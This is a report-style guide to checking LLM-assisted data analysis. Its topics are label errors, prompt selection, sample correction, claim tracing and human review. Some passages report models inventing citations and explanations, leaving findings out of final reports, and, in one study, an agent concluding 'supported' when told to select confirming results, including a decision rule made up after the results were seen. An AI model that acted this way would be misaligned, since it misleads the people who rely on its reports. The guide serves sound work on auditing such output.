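In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often label errors change a study's result. They took 37 labelling tasks from published social science research and had 18 models label the same texts with several versions of the prompt, producing 13 million labels. They then used these labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos in Britain contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They counted a conclusion as wrong if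 it differed from the one based on human labels.

The best models led to a wrong conclusion for about 31% of hypotheses, and the smallest models for about 50%. Missed effects were more common than false ones. Even when an effect was correctly detected, the estimate of its size was often wrong.

Error rates ranged from 5% for detecting humour to over 65% for classifying political ideology with some models and prompts. Deciding whether a contract is dispensable is probably one of the harder tasks, because it depends on knowledge that isn't in the text. Baumann and colleagues found no correlation between how well people agreed on a task and the models' error rate, so a task isn't necessarily safe to give a model just because people agree on the answers. Error rates were highest, at nearly 70%, for results close to the 0.05 significance threshold.

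These figures call for some caution. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones probably make fewer labelling errors. Human labels contain errors too. The method also counts a conclusion as changed whenever a p-value crosses the 0.05 threshold, even if it moves only slightly.

The wording of the prompt had little effect on average, but someone who wants a particular result can look for a wording that produces it. By choosing among only the models and prompts in the study, Baumann and colleagues could produce a statistically significant result for 94.4% of the hypotheses with no real effect, and could reverse the direction of a real difference in 68.3% of cases. A reader who sees only the final prompt can't tell whether anyone chose it for its result.

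### Committing to a model that does not exist yet

An ordinary advance plan gives little protection here, because an analyst can try many prompts on the data before writing the plan. In June 2026, Thomas and colleagues proposed a way to prevent this:

1. The researcher develops the prompt and settings on current models.
2. The researcher publishes a dated plan with the exact prompt, the settings, the statistical test and rules for which future models are eligible.
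3. When a company releases the first eligible model, the researcher runs the plan on it and reports the result.

Nobody can adjust a prompt to the errors of a model that isn't available yet, but the method works only if those errors differ from one model to the next. The researchers tested whether they do, using two tasks whose true answers they knew. In one, models judged whether each of 100 scientific peer reviews was written by AI. The right answer was 0%, because all the reviews dated from 2020, before chatbots were widely available. In the other, models compared 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and said which day had fewer calories. The later day should have had fewer about half the time.

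The team tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on models from four companies. They counted a result as manipulated if it was at least three percentage points above the true value. With the next model, 17 of the 23 manipulated results for the peer reviews disappeared, as did 32 of the 44 for the diaries. The team also followed its own method, publishing a plan on 25 March 2026 and then waiting for the next eligible model. That model, Grok 4.20, appeared six days later. Six of the seven prompts that had produced a false result on the previous model did not produce one on Grok.

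The diary results may make the method look better than it is. A model that guessed at random would put the later day lower in at least 53 of 100 pairs about 31% of the time. Some of the 44 manipulated results were therefore probably luck, and another run of the same model might not have repeated them either. The peer reviews are stronger evidence, because any review labelled as AI-written was an error.

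Someone who published a plan on a random day between August 2025 and May 2026 would have waited a median of only 10.3 days for a new model. But many institutions can use only the models they have approved, as the VA's reliance on an older one shows, and approval may take months. Thomas and colleagues found that a new model detected real effects about as well as repeating the analysis with the old one, but it can still make unintended errors. It might also misclassify nursing students' descriptions of their work as complaints, so someone has to read some of the comments to check.

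### Correcting the total with a hand-labelled sample

The agency with 1,000 contracts can use a fairly small sample to correct the model's count:

1. The analyst takes 100 contracts at random from the 180 that the model flagged, and another 100 from the 820 that it did not flag.
2. The analyst mixes the two sets and removes the model's labels, so that nobody knows which contracts were flagged.
3. Someone who knows the services reads each contract in full and decides whether it is dispensable, using the same written definition as the model. A colleague labels some of the same contracts independently, and frequent disagreements mean that the definition needs more detail.
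4. The analyst calculates the share of dispensable contracts in each sample and applies it to all the contracts in that group.

Suppose the reader judges 50 of the 100 flagged contracts dispensable, and 1 of the 100 unflagged ones. The estimated total is

180 × 0.50 + 820 × 0.01 = 90 + 8.2 ≈ 98 contracts, or 9.8%.

The model's count was 18%, and the estimated true share is 10%. The sample from the unflagged group is necessary because a reader who saw only flagged contracts could not estimate how many the model had missed. That sample is also the main source of uncertainty, because finding one dispensable contract in 100 is compatible with a true rate of about 5%, which would mean about 45 missed contracts. Allowing for chance in both samples, the total number of dispensable contracts could be roughly 80 to 140.

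The same correction removes the false difference between Nursing and Business. A reader would find that about a third of the 108 flagged Nursing comments are complaints, compared with about two-thirds of the 54 flagged Business comments. That makes about 36 complaints in each subject, plus about four that the model missed. The college needs a separate sample for each subject, because applying an average error rate to both would leave part of the false difference in place. It also needs new samples whenever the survey, the model or the prompt changes, because the error rates can change too.

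More elaborate corrections combine a few human labels with many from a model. Baumann and colleagues tested several and found that the best ones reduced false positives to the intended rate but missed real effects up to 60 percentage points more often. An office with a simple question may not need the model's labels at all. When Baumann and colleagues used 100 human labels alone, they had a false-positive rate of about 10%, compared with 30% to 40% when they combined human and model labels without correction. But small samples also miss many real effects, and even with 1,000 human labels, about 20% of all conclusions were wrong.

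A corrected total is useful for planning. The agency now knows that about a tenth of its contracts are dispensable, so it shouldn't budget for savings from all 180 on the list. But the correction doesn't change any contract's label. About 90 of the 180 listed contracts are for needed services, and the calculation can't show which ones. Cancelling the whole list would end those services, possibly including the maintenance of ceiling lifts.

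The agency can safely cancel a contract only after someone has read it. The reader has already judged 100 of the 180 flagged contracts, and about half of the remaining 80 are dispensable. Reading those 80 brings the total read to 280 contracts instead of 1,000, and those 280 include about 90 of the 100 that the agency could do without. Most of the remaining 10 or so are among the 720 unflagged contracts that nobody has read. They will continue until someone reviews them for another reason, which costs the agency some money but doesn't interrupt a service.

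## Checking the written report against the results

Suppose the example college has corrected its calculation, tested its trends and tried other reasonable methods, and now has a table of correct results for all 40 programmes. But the administrator who makes the decision will probably read only the two-page memo that a model writes from the table.

Even when a program has calculated every figure, the model can introduce errors when it writes the memo. It may copy a number from the wrong column, leave out a warning or add a plausible but unsupported explanation. Checks against row counts and official totals can't catch these mistakes because they only test the calculation.

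### Six faults in one memo

The table shows six faults that a draft of the college's memo might contain, with a corrected version of each sentence.

| Fault | Sentence in the draft | Corrected sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | Accounting's average intake fell by 41%, from 111 to 75.5 new students. | Accounting's average intake fell by 32%, from 111 to 75.5 new students. |
| Dropped caveat | History's intake is stable. | History's average intake fell by 6%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 36% to a rise of 39%. |
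| Association written as a cause | Advertising brings in new students. | The programme that spent most on advertising also grew most. The other five showed no clear relation. |
| Chosen baseline year | History has lost 31% of its intake since 2023. | History's average intake fell by 6% between 2022–2023 and 2025–2026. |
| Invented reason | Accounting is declining because students fear that AI will replace accountants. | Accounting is declining. The enrolment file does not show why. |
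| Misread chart | Accounting has lost more than four-fifths of its new students since 2022. | Accounting's intake fell by 41%, from 118 in 2022 to 70 in 2026. |

The wrong number is hard to spot because 41% does appear in the results. It is the fall between the single years 2022 and 2026, but the sentence gives two-year averages, which differ by 32%. Someone who searched the results for "41%" would find it and might approve the sentence, so the checker has to confirm that the figure belongs to the comparison in the sentence. Changes in percentages are also easy to misreport. If retention falls from 80% to 76%, it has fallen by 4 percentage points, or by 5%, and a memo that reports a fall of "4%" is wrong.

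The sentence "History's intake is stable" leaves out the warning that the counts are too small to rule out a real decline. The caveat should be in the same sentence as the claim, because many readers won't read past the first paragraph to a list of limitations on the second page.

The sentence about advertising is a causal claim, even though it doesn't contain a word such as "because". Verbs like "boosts", "drives" and "brings in" also imply a cause. The college's data can't support such a claim, because the whole relationship comes from a single programme.

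The 31% fall since 2023, from 29 students to 20, is calculated correctly, but the writer has picked a high starting year. Checking the number won't reveal this, so the checker has to compare the years in the sentence with those in the college's plan.

### How well models report what they find

Two tests from 2026 measured how well agents turn data into written findings. *Data Analysis in the Wild* (Hasegawa, Sampat and colleagues, 2026) used six government data sets that came with reports by specialists. The agents explored the data without being given a question and wrote down what they found. GPT-4o then compared specialists' findings with the agents' closest matches and scored each of the 280 pairs from 1 to 5.

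The agents usually found the right topic but less often made the same main argument as the specialists. None of their findings scored 3 or higher for matching the specialists' quantities. An agent could score low by correctly reporting a different figure or by leaving figures out, so these scores don't mean every number was wrong. Still, an administrator who needed the specialists' figures would not have got them. The best model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.6, and later models may do better.

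In *Hunt Instead of Wait*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) let agents explore hospital records, data from wearable devices and company accounts. The agents wrote a note after each step and a report at the end, and the researchers checked both against a list of known facts. On the company accounts, Claude 4.5 Sonnet's notes supported 78% of these facts, but its final report supported only 61%. For DeepSeek V3.2, the share fell from 60% to 38%. The notes would be expected to cover more because they are longer. GPT-5.1's final reports did better than its notes, but for some models, much of what the analysis found was missing from the final report.

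Models also left out numbers that they had retrieved correctly, partly because their instructions were to describe patterns instead of listing figures. The college should therefore ask for the number and the comparison in every sentence that reports a change.

### Reasons that are not in the data

Liu and colleagues also checked 1,850 written findings for true statements that the agent could not have learned from the data. The average rate ranged from 0.6% to 5.7%, depending on the model. In a typical case, a model attributed a change in a company's finances to an acquisition that did not appear in the data. In a more dangerous case, from the hospital records, a query returned only part of a patient's medication list, and the model added drugs that doctors commonly prescribe for the patient's condition.

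A memo contains many findings, so the chance of at least one such addition is higher than these rates. If each of 20 findings has the same independent risk, that chance is about 12% with the best model in the test and 69% with the worst. The researchers counted only additions that happened to be true, so the total rate of unsupported statements was probably higher.

Even a true addition to the memo can mislead the college. Students across the country may be worried about AI and accounting jobs, but the memo presents this as the explanation for the college's own figures, when the cause might be a new competitor nearby or a change in the entry requirements. An administrator who believes the explanation may close the programme, because the college can't change a national trend. If the cause was the entry requirements, the college could easily change them back.

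In a separate review of 206 failures, the researchers found causal claims that the data did not support, and cases where a model had read a downward trend as an upward one. A short script can catch a reversed trend by comparing the word "rose" or "fell" with the sign of the result. Someone has to ask where each causal claim came from, because a script can't tell whether it is true.

### Correct estimates and a wrong verdict

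A memo's estimates can be reasonable and still not justify its conclusion. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* by asking two coding agents whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.7, and OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, each analysed the same survey data 20 times after a neutral request. In another 20 runs per agent, the researchers told the agents to try defensible approaches and "select the results that most closely align with the hypothesis".

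| | Claude Code, neutral | Claude Code, confirming | Codex, neutral | Codex, confirming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates that were negative and significant | 18.7% | 26.0% | 23.4% | 24.7% |
| Runs that concluded "supported" | 2 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Plans with a decision rule | 11 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

A negative estimate means that immigration reduces support, as the hypothesis predicts. The confirming instruction changed Claude Code's estimates so little that the difference could be due to chance, but the share of runs in which Claude Code reported that the hypothesis was supported rose from 10% to 90%. Anyone who checked only the estimates would have concluded that the instruction had almost no effect. Codex's estimates and conclusions both changed little.

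Alizadeh and colleagues trace the change to missing decision rules. A decision rule sets in advance which results would count as support, for example that at least four of six estimates must be negative and significant. After the confirming instruction, 12 of Claude Code's plans had no such rule, and at least 10 of those runs concluded that the data supported the hypothesis. With the neutral request, two of the nine runs without a rule reached that conclusion, and none of the 11 runs with a rule did.

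Missing rules can't be the whole explanation. Eighteen runs concluded "supported" and only 12 lacked a rule, so at least six of the eight runs with a rule also concluded "supported". Codex almost never wrote a rule but still seldom claimed support. It also matters whether the agent uses the rule it has written. Under the neutral request, 10 of Claude Code's 20 conclusions quoted a rule from the plan, but only two did after the confirming instruction. One run made up a new rule after seeing the results, based on how many estimates pointed in the expected direction.

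The experiment covers one question and two agents, and only one agent showed the large effect. People also draw conclusions that don't match their estimates. When 73 teams analysed the same question, the share of supportive test results explained only about a third of the variation in their conclusions.

Asking a model to "write the case for closing Accounting" comes close to telling it to select favourable results. The college already has a rule for when the memo may call a programme "declining". The analysis script should apply that rule and label each programme "declining", "not declining" or "unresolved" in the results table. The model that writes the memo then has to use that label.

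### Misread charts

Charts can mislead people as well as models, even when the axis labels are correct. Suppose the memo includes a bar chart of Accounting's intake with a vertical axis that starts at 60 instead of 0. The bar for 2022 is then 58 units tall (118 − 60) and the bar for 2026 is 10 units tall (70 − 60). The second bar is about a sixth as tall as the first, so at a glance the intake appears to have fallen by 83%, when it actually fell by 41%.

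Models make mistakes with axes when they draw charts. Hasegawa and colleagues found that 6.8% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's wrong answers in a separate question-answering test were chart errors, typically an axis that did not match the period in the question.

Models also misread charts that other people have drawn, for instance when an analyst pastes in a picture from a dashboard or a scanned report. They are good at simple bar and line charts, with scores of around 90% on CharXiv, an established test. Surge AI's *Chartography* is a harder test, with specialised charts from fields such as medicine, engineering and finance. Professionals who use these charts wrote the questions and set an acceptable range for each answer. In late November 2026 the leading scores were:

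| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 71.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 71.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.3% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 53.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46.2% |

The best score was 45% when the test came out, so progress has been fast. But Claude Fable 5.1, which came first in ClickHouse's test of data analysis, is far behind the leaders on this chart-reading test. An institution can't assume that a model that calculates well also reads charts well.

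Surge AI reports that models often followed the right curve but read the wrong value from it, for example by reading a peak two gridlines too low. The models also missed thin or overlapping lines. In one diagram of flows between sectors, every model found the largest flow into a sector but missed three thinner ones beside it. The rest of a model's calculation was often correct after a misreading, which made the wrong answer look convincing. Longer reasoning tended to preserve the misreading instead of correcting it.

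An enrolment chart with one line is fairly easy for a model to read, but one with 40 overlapping lines has several features that make charts hard to read. The simplest solution is to give the model the table behind the chart. If only a picture exists, a person should first read the values that matter and write them down for the model. The checker should compare every chart in the finished memo with the results table, starting with the axes, years and line labels.

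### False citations in a health workforce plan

Memos often support their recommendations with outside research, and a model can invent that research too. In May 2025, the government of Newfoundland and Labrador, a Canadian province short of doctors and nurses, published a 526-page health workforce plan. The consulting firm Deloitte had written it for nearly 1.6 million Canadian dollars. The Independent's *Major N.L. healthcare report contains errors likely generated by A.I* reported in November 2025 that at least four of the plan's citations did not exist or appeared not to.

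Two of the false citations were for claims about cost. The plan stated that financial incentives for staff would cost less than recruiting and training new employees, and cited a study of a programme to retain rural nurses. Martha MacLeod, one of the researchers the plan named, told The Independent that her team "never did do a cost-effectiveness analysis" and lacked the financial data to do one. The plan also said local recruitment was typically the most cost-effective strategy, and named Gail Tomblin Murphy as an author of the paper it cited. She said that the paper did not exist and that she had worked with only three of the six other people listed.

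A third citation, about the workload of respiratory therapists, linked to an article on a different subject on a real journal's website. Opening the link would have exposed the problem.

Deloitte Canada replied four days after the story appeared. According to The Independent's *Deloitte breaks silence on N.L. healthcare report*, the firm stood by its recommendations and said AI had been "selectively used to support a small number of research citations". It promised to correct the citations and said the corrections did not affect the findings.

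That defence is weak for the claims about costs. Incentives may well save money, but an invented study is not evidence that they do. The plan should have cited any other evidence Deloitte had. If there was none, the province was spending public money on the basis of an unsupported claim. Chris Bruce, a resident who complained to the province's accounting regulator, argues in The Independent's *Accounting watchdog to investigate Deloitte over fake citations in $1.6M healthcare report* that researchers should review the literature before drawing conclusions. An analyst who asks a model to "find a source for this sentence" has already drawn the conclusion, and the model may produce a source to fit it.

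The regulator opened an investigation but later decided it could not investigate Deloitte Inc., the legal entity that produced the plan, Brake (2026) reports in *Deloitte used AI in $1.6M government report*. Brake (2026) also reports, in *Watchdog says it can’t investigate Deloitte over use of AI*, that internal emails showed Deloitte had helped write the government's response to the original story.

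CISAC's *The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity* lists similar cases, including a White House report on health. A report by the EU's cybersecurity agency had 26 incorrect footnotes out of 492. At least six of the 67 academic citations in South Africa's draft AI policy were false, and South Africa withdrew the draft. In Australia, Deloitte apologised to a government department for another flawed report and admitted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed".

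Checking only a sample of the sources is risky. Someone who opened ten of South Africa's 67 sources at random would have had about a 36% chance of finding no false ones and approving the whole list. A short memo usually has few enough sources for one person to open them all.

### Tracing every claim to its evidence

Liu and colleagues linked each finding in their test to the query behind it and the output the query returned, so that a reader could verify it. An office can do the same for a memo with a spreadsheet:

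1. **Freeze the evidence.** The analyst saves the final results table, the script and a list of caveats. Nobody changes them while checking the memo. If the checker finds an error in them, the analyst corrects it, and the check starts again.
2. **Split the memo into claims.** Each number, comparison, verdict and reason gets its own row, including those in headings and chart captions. "Accounting fell by 32% because of a new competitor" contains two claims.
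3. **Link each figure to a cell and a line of code.** The checker finds the cell in the results table and the line in the script that calculated it. The number, unit, direction, years and group of students must all match the sentence.
4. **Compare each verdict with the written rule.** Words such as "declining" and "stable" need a rule from the plan. Without one, the memo should give only the figure and its confidence interval.
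5. **Justify each causal word.** The checker marks every "because", "led to", "due to" and "boosts", and asks what comparison rules out other explanations. If there is none, the sentence should describe the relation without claiming a cause.
6. **Open each source.** The checker confirms that it exists, that the authors and title are right, that it supports the claim, and that it concerns a similar institution. A working link is not enough.
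7. **Deal with whatever is left.** The analyst deletes claims that have no evidence. An administrator's opinion can stay if the memo labels it as an opinion and names the person who holds it.

For the example college, part of the completed spreadsheet could look like this:

| Claim in the draft | Evidence | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting's average intake fell by 41% | Accounting row, "change" column, script line 48: −32% | Correct the number |
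| Accounting is declining | Main analysis and all ten runs meet the college's rule | Keep |
| Students fear that AI will replace accountants | None | Delete |
| Closing seven programmes would save over $2 million | None, because the file contains no costs | Delete |
| Accounting enrolments are falling nationally | A report that the model cited | Open the report before deciding |

The model can add a reference to the table cell each number came from as it writes, which saves the checker time. But the model can give a wrong reference, so a script should compare the number in the sentence with the number in the cell. A safer method is for the model to leave blanks for the numbers, as in "Accounting's average intake fell by ___", and for the script to fill them in from the table. This prevents copying errors, but the words around a correct number can still be wrong.

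Tracing claims back to the results can't reveal what the memo leaves out. The checker therefore also goes through the results table and the list of caveats, asking whether the memo includes everything that could change the decision. In the college's case, this would show that the draft never mentions Media Studies, which the first memo had wrongly listed for closure.

The links also can't show that the results are right. If the script had dropped 60 Biology students, a sentence about a 20% fall would still match its cell. The college has to finish checking the calculation before it starts on the memo.

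After these corrections, the passage on the three programmes could read:

> Between 2022–2023 and 2025–2026, Accounting's average intake fell by 32%, from 111 to 75.5 new students a year (95% confidence interval: a fall of 16% to 45%). Accounting meets the college's rule for a declining programme. History's average fell by 6%, from 26.5 to 25, but the programme is so small that the true change could be anything from a fall of 36% to a rise of 39%. Media Studies, including Film, rose by 2%, from 62.5 to 64. The enrolment file does not show what caused these changes or what closing a programme would save.

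## Organising human review

Most of the example college's checks depend on a person to notice that 60 students are missing, recalculate a retention rate or open a cited report. Institutions also like to tell staff and the public that a person reviews whatever the model produces. The protection this review gives depends on how many errors the reviewers find.

### How many errors people find

For decades, researchers have tested how well people find errors by planting them in spreadsheets. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) reports an average detection rate of 60% over nine such experiments with more than 1,000 participants.

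Some errors are much harder to find than others. In one experiment, fewer than 10% of experienced spreadsheet developers noticed three of the 14 errors, and nobody found all 14. Omissions are particularly hard to spot because a forgotten cost leaves nothing on the page to look wrong. People who inspect program code on their own find only 20% to 40% of its errors. In a 1993 study that Panko cites, experienced spreadsheet users worked faster than others but found no more errors.

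Adding reviewers helps. Panko (1999), in *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, gave 60 students a spreadsheet with eight planted errors. Working alone, they found 63% of the errors. They then met in groups of three and found 83%. If every student had an independent 63% chance of noticing each error, three students together would find 95%, so some errors must be hard for almost everyone to notice.

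The groups found no new errors in their meetings. They only pooled what members had already found, and one group dropped an error that a member had spotted. An office could therefore have its reviewers work separately and then merge their written lists. The students were also overconfident when they worked alone, so a reviewer's feeling that a memo has no errors is weak evidence that it has none.

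### Reviewing an analysis that a model wrote

In *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?*, Gu, Shang and colleagues (2023) watched 22 analysts at a large software company check the work of an early OpenAI tool that answered questions by running code. The analysts could see the tool's explanation, its code and the data at each step. They carried out 52 reviews, 39 of them on analyses with errors. The study describes how the analysts worked but doesn't report how often they caught the errors overall.

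In 41 of the 52 reviews, the analysts began with the model's procedure, and they often turned to the data only after something looked odd. Reviewers who work in this order can miss errors. In one task, the model had to count the items bought in November that were returned, and it counted units instead of distinct products. One analyst looked through the original data, used the model's explanation and code to work out what the answer should be, and approved the result because it matched. This check couldn't reveal the error because the expected answer was based on the model's interpretation of the question.

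Analysts found other errors by looking closely at the data. For example, the model's list of top-rated Nivea products left out everything under the separate brand name "Nivea Men". Analysts who didn't know the programming language could often follow the steps if they had used a database or spreadsheet language. Gu and colleagues also found that participants often noticed errors faster when the model stated its assumptions about the data, so an office should ask for a list of assumptions with every analysis.

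Administrators usually have less technical experience than these analysts. In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, Virk and Liu (2025) asked ten marketing and sales professionals to find flaws in eight analyses of a television company's sales. The participants saw a plain-language explanation but no code. Each task included a warning that the AI often makes mistakes, and the three best reviewers earned a bonus.

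Even so, the ten participants found no flaw consistently, and each of them missed some of the serious ones. Several flaws took no technical knowledge to spot. One task asked how much sales would rise with the best price between $800 and $1,200, but the model tested only $1,000. Five participants noticed this. Most did not notice that an analysis of sudden sales peaks ignored holidays, although they worked in marketing.

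In a second survey, Virk and Liu split the explanations into clearly separated steps, and eight of nine people noticed the problem with the price. When the researchers also listed two alternative methods for each step, only four of nine noticed it, though the alternatives seemed to help on some other tasks. These groups are too small for firm conclusions, but separating the steps takes almost no extra work. The analyses came from Llama 3.1, an old model. Newer models probably make fewer such errors, but that doesn't make people better at finding the rest.

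### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook its errors. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two effects. People follow wrong advice, as when a dean cuts a Biology post because a memo reports a false fall of 20%. They also miss problems the machine didn't flag, as when nobody looks at a programme the memo leaves out.

Training does not remove automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from summer 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3%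 for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those with unaltered recommendations.

The trial had no group without AI advice, so it can't show whether the doctors would have done better alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnosis study of 223 health professionals that made this comparison. Correct advice improved accuracy a great deal, but wrong advice reduced it below the level people achieved without advice.

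The effect can be large when people have come to trust a system. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of inexperienced radiologists fell from 80% to 20%, and that of very experienced radiologists from 82% to 46%. The same could happen at a college if a tool produces several good reports before its first bad one.

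Other studies found less bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Many of the nine tested online workers on tasks they knew nothing about, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence was much weaker or absent when experts did tasks from their own jobs. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in real clinics, found no detectable difference between the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's assessment and those of doctors who didn't. This suggests the doctors didn't simply copy the assessments, although it doesn't show that they would have caught a wrong one.

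Expertise and a stake in the result therefore probably reduce the bias, but the radiologists' results show that they are not enough. How a model presents its answer also affects reviewers. According to *Is That Clear?* (2026), earlier research found that explanations can make people rely more on a model's answers, while sources help them reject wrong ones. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) adds that fluent prose and citations can hide factual errors, and its evaluators found the checking overwhelming. Reviewers need to see the table cell and line of code behind a claim more than they need further explanation from the model.

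A manager can also watch how people review. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises a study of 77 people who worked with a model that gave plausible false information. Those who relied on it too much often did not read the task properly and copied whole paragraphs. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) notes that people are especially likely to skip independent checks when they have a lot to think about.

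### Whether advice improves the decision

A reviewer who resists bad advice may still not benefit from good advice. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) tested this in a court in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decides at a first hearing whether to release an arrested person without payment or require cash bail. In a randomly chosen half of 1,891 cases, the judge saw a recommendation for one of these options, based on a risk score calculated from the person's age and criminal history.

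The judge agreed with the recommendation in about 70% of cases without seeing it, and in about 75% after seeing it. Seeing it changed some decisions but did not significantly change the error rate. An error here means requiring bail from someone who would have behaved well, or releasing someone who then missed a court date or committed a crime.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated that the score, deciding alone, would have required unnecessary bail more often than the judge did. Llama 3, a language model given the same facts as the score, was also harsher and less accurate than the judge. Both comparisons give a range of possible differences, because nobody can observe how a person held on bail would have behaved if released. The data are interim results from about 40% of the trial's cases, and Llama 3 is far behind current models.

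*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which fifty doctors trained in family, internal or emergency medicine diagnosed written cases. Those with access to a language model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

The person did better than the software in the court, but the software did better in the written cases. This may be because a written case includes all the relevant facts, while a judge may learn things at a hearing that no score includes. Neither experiment tested this explanation. If it is correct, reviewers add most when they bring information that the model didn't have.

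### Objections to human oversight

Ben Green, who studies government use of algorithms, argues that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. People often can't provide the oversight required of them, but the rules still make a flawed system look safe. They also shift blame from the officials who chose the system to the person who reviews its output. He wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works.

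The Veterans Affairs contract review fits this argument. The agency justified it by pointing to human review, but employees had described hurried reviews with almost no room to defend a contract. A college could likewise add "reviewed by the registrar" to a memo that the registrar had ten minutes to read. Green's objection is convincing wherever nobody has tested the review. The best reply is to measure how many errors the reviewers catch, and to stop using the model for a task if they catch too few.

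A second model can review faster than a person, and perhaps better. It can read every line of a long script in minutes without getting tired, but it can seem thorough and still miss errors. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model* (2025), researchers put deliberate errors into data that people had extracted from documents, and asked a model to check the data. It caught one of ten wrong publication dates. It missed all 40 cells that the researchers had filled by swapping rows or columns, and cited page numbers to support the wrong entries. Newer models would probably do much better, but an office should still test its own reviewing model with planted errors.

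A second model also has only the information in its files. If nobody recorded that the registrar changed Biology's code, the model can at best flag a possible change, but the registrar can confirm it. This local knowledge is the strongest reason to keep people in the review, but it helps only if the person who has it sees the relevant row. That person may also have a stake in the result, as a History professor would when reviewing a memo about closing History.

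Human review is also needed so that somebody is responsible for deciding how much worse it is to close a healthy programme than to keep a failing one, and for explaining that choice to the people it affects. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that automation bias appears to vary with accountability, so being responsible may make reviewers more careful, though it doesn't improve their arithmetic.

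The college can use both human reviewers and a model. The human reviewers should write down their findings before they read the model's, because a list of suspected errors can discourage them from looking elsewhere. They may also accept the model's wrong suggestions. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (Panko, 2007) cites an experiment in which students with a grammar checker made more errors than students without one, because they often accepted its bad suggestions.

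### Comparing ways to review

The times in the table are rough estimates for a memo on 40 programmes.

| Design | What it can catch | What it tends to miss | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the final memo | Unclear or implausible claims | Errors in the calculation, and anything the memo omits | Under an hour |
| Reading the code | Wrong filters, joins and definitions | Faults in the data file | Half a day |
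| Independent recalculation | Wrong code and misread questions | Faults in data that both calculations use | One or two days |
| Estimate before reading | Results that conflict with local knowledge | Small errors | An hour |
| Planted errors | Inattentive reviewers | Real errors, which it does not look for | Two hours |

Having a reviewer read only the finished memo takes the least effort, but it is the weakest form of review. Panko found no evidence that looking over a spreadsheet for reasonableness substantially reduces errors, or that it catches the most serious ones. A reviewer who reads only one memo also can't tell whether another analysis that looked just as sound would have reached the opposite conclusion.

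A reviewer who reads the code can see decisions that the memo leaves out, but one reader will miss many errors. In one programming experiment that Panko cites, individuals found 23% of planted errors and teams of three found 44%. Breaking the task up helps. Balaji and colleagues link each decision to the lines of code behind it and let a reviewer judge the decision without seeing how it changes the result. The college's reviewer could work through a similar list, with entries such as "excludes students who withdrew before 15 October".

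An independent recalculation works only if the second person starts from the written question and the original records. Someone who first reads the model's explanation may repeat its mistake, like the analyst who approved the count of returned items.

Asking reviewers for an estimate before they see the model's answer is a cognitive forcing function, a step that makes people think for themselves. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that such steps reduce over-reliance. However, *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) compared several such steps on AI-written plans and drafts, and found few significant differences in how often people accepted faulty work.

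People who make their own estimate first can still be swayed by bad advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI's estimate and could revise their own. In 67 of 560 assessments, they followed the AI's advice and moved their estimate across a 25% threshold. This corrected a wrong answer in 29 cases and replaced a right one in 38. Time pressure didn't make such reversals more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. Recording the first estimates made the harmful changes visible. An office can also record reviewers' first estimates and require a reason whenever a reviewer abandons one.

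### How many figures to check

Suppose that 5% of the figures in a long table are wrong and a reviewer checks 20 at random. Each has a 95% chance of being right, so the chance of meeting at least one error is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64, or 64%.

To raise this to 95%, the reviewer has to check 59 figures. But people don't notice every error they look at. If the reviewer notices 60% of them, as in the spreadsheet experiments, each check has only a 3% chance of exposing an error (0.05 × 0.60). The chance for 20 checks is then

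1 − 0.97²⁰ = 0.46, or 46%.

| Figures checked | Finds an error, if the reviewer notices all | Finds an error, if the reviewer notices 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 26% |
| 20 | 64% | 46% |
| 40 | 87% | 70% |
| 59 | 95% | 83% |
| 99 | 99% | 95% |

A sample in which a reviewer finds no errors is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems. Finding no errors in 20 figures is compatible with an error rate of up to 14%, even if the reviewer catches every error. If the reviewer catches only 60% of errors, the rate could be up to about 23%.

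The calculation also helps to divide work between two people. If both check the same 20 figures and their mistakes are independent, they have a 58% chance of finding an error. If each checks a different 20, the chance is 70%. Separate samples are therefore better for finding out whether a table has errors, but both people should check the few figures that decide whether a programme closes.

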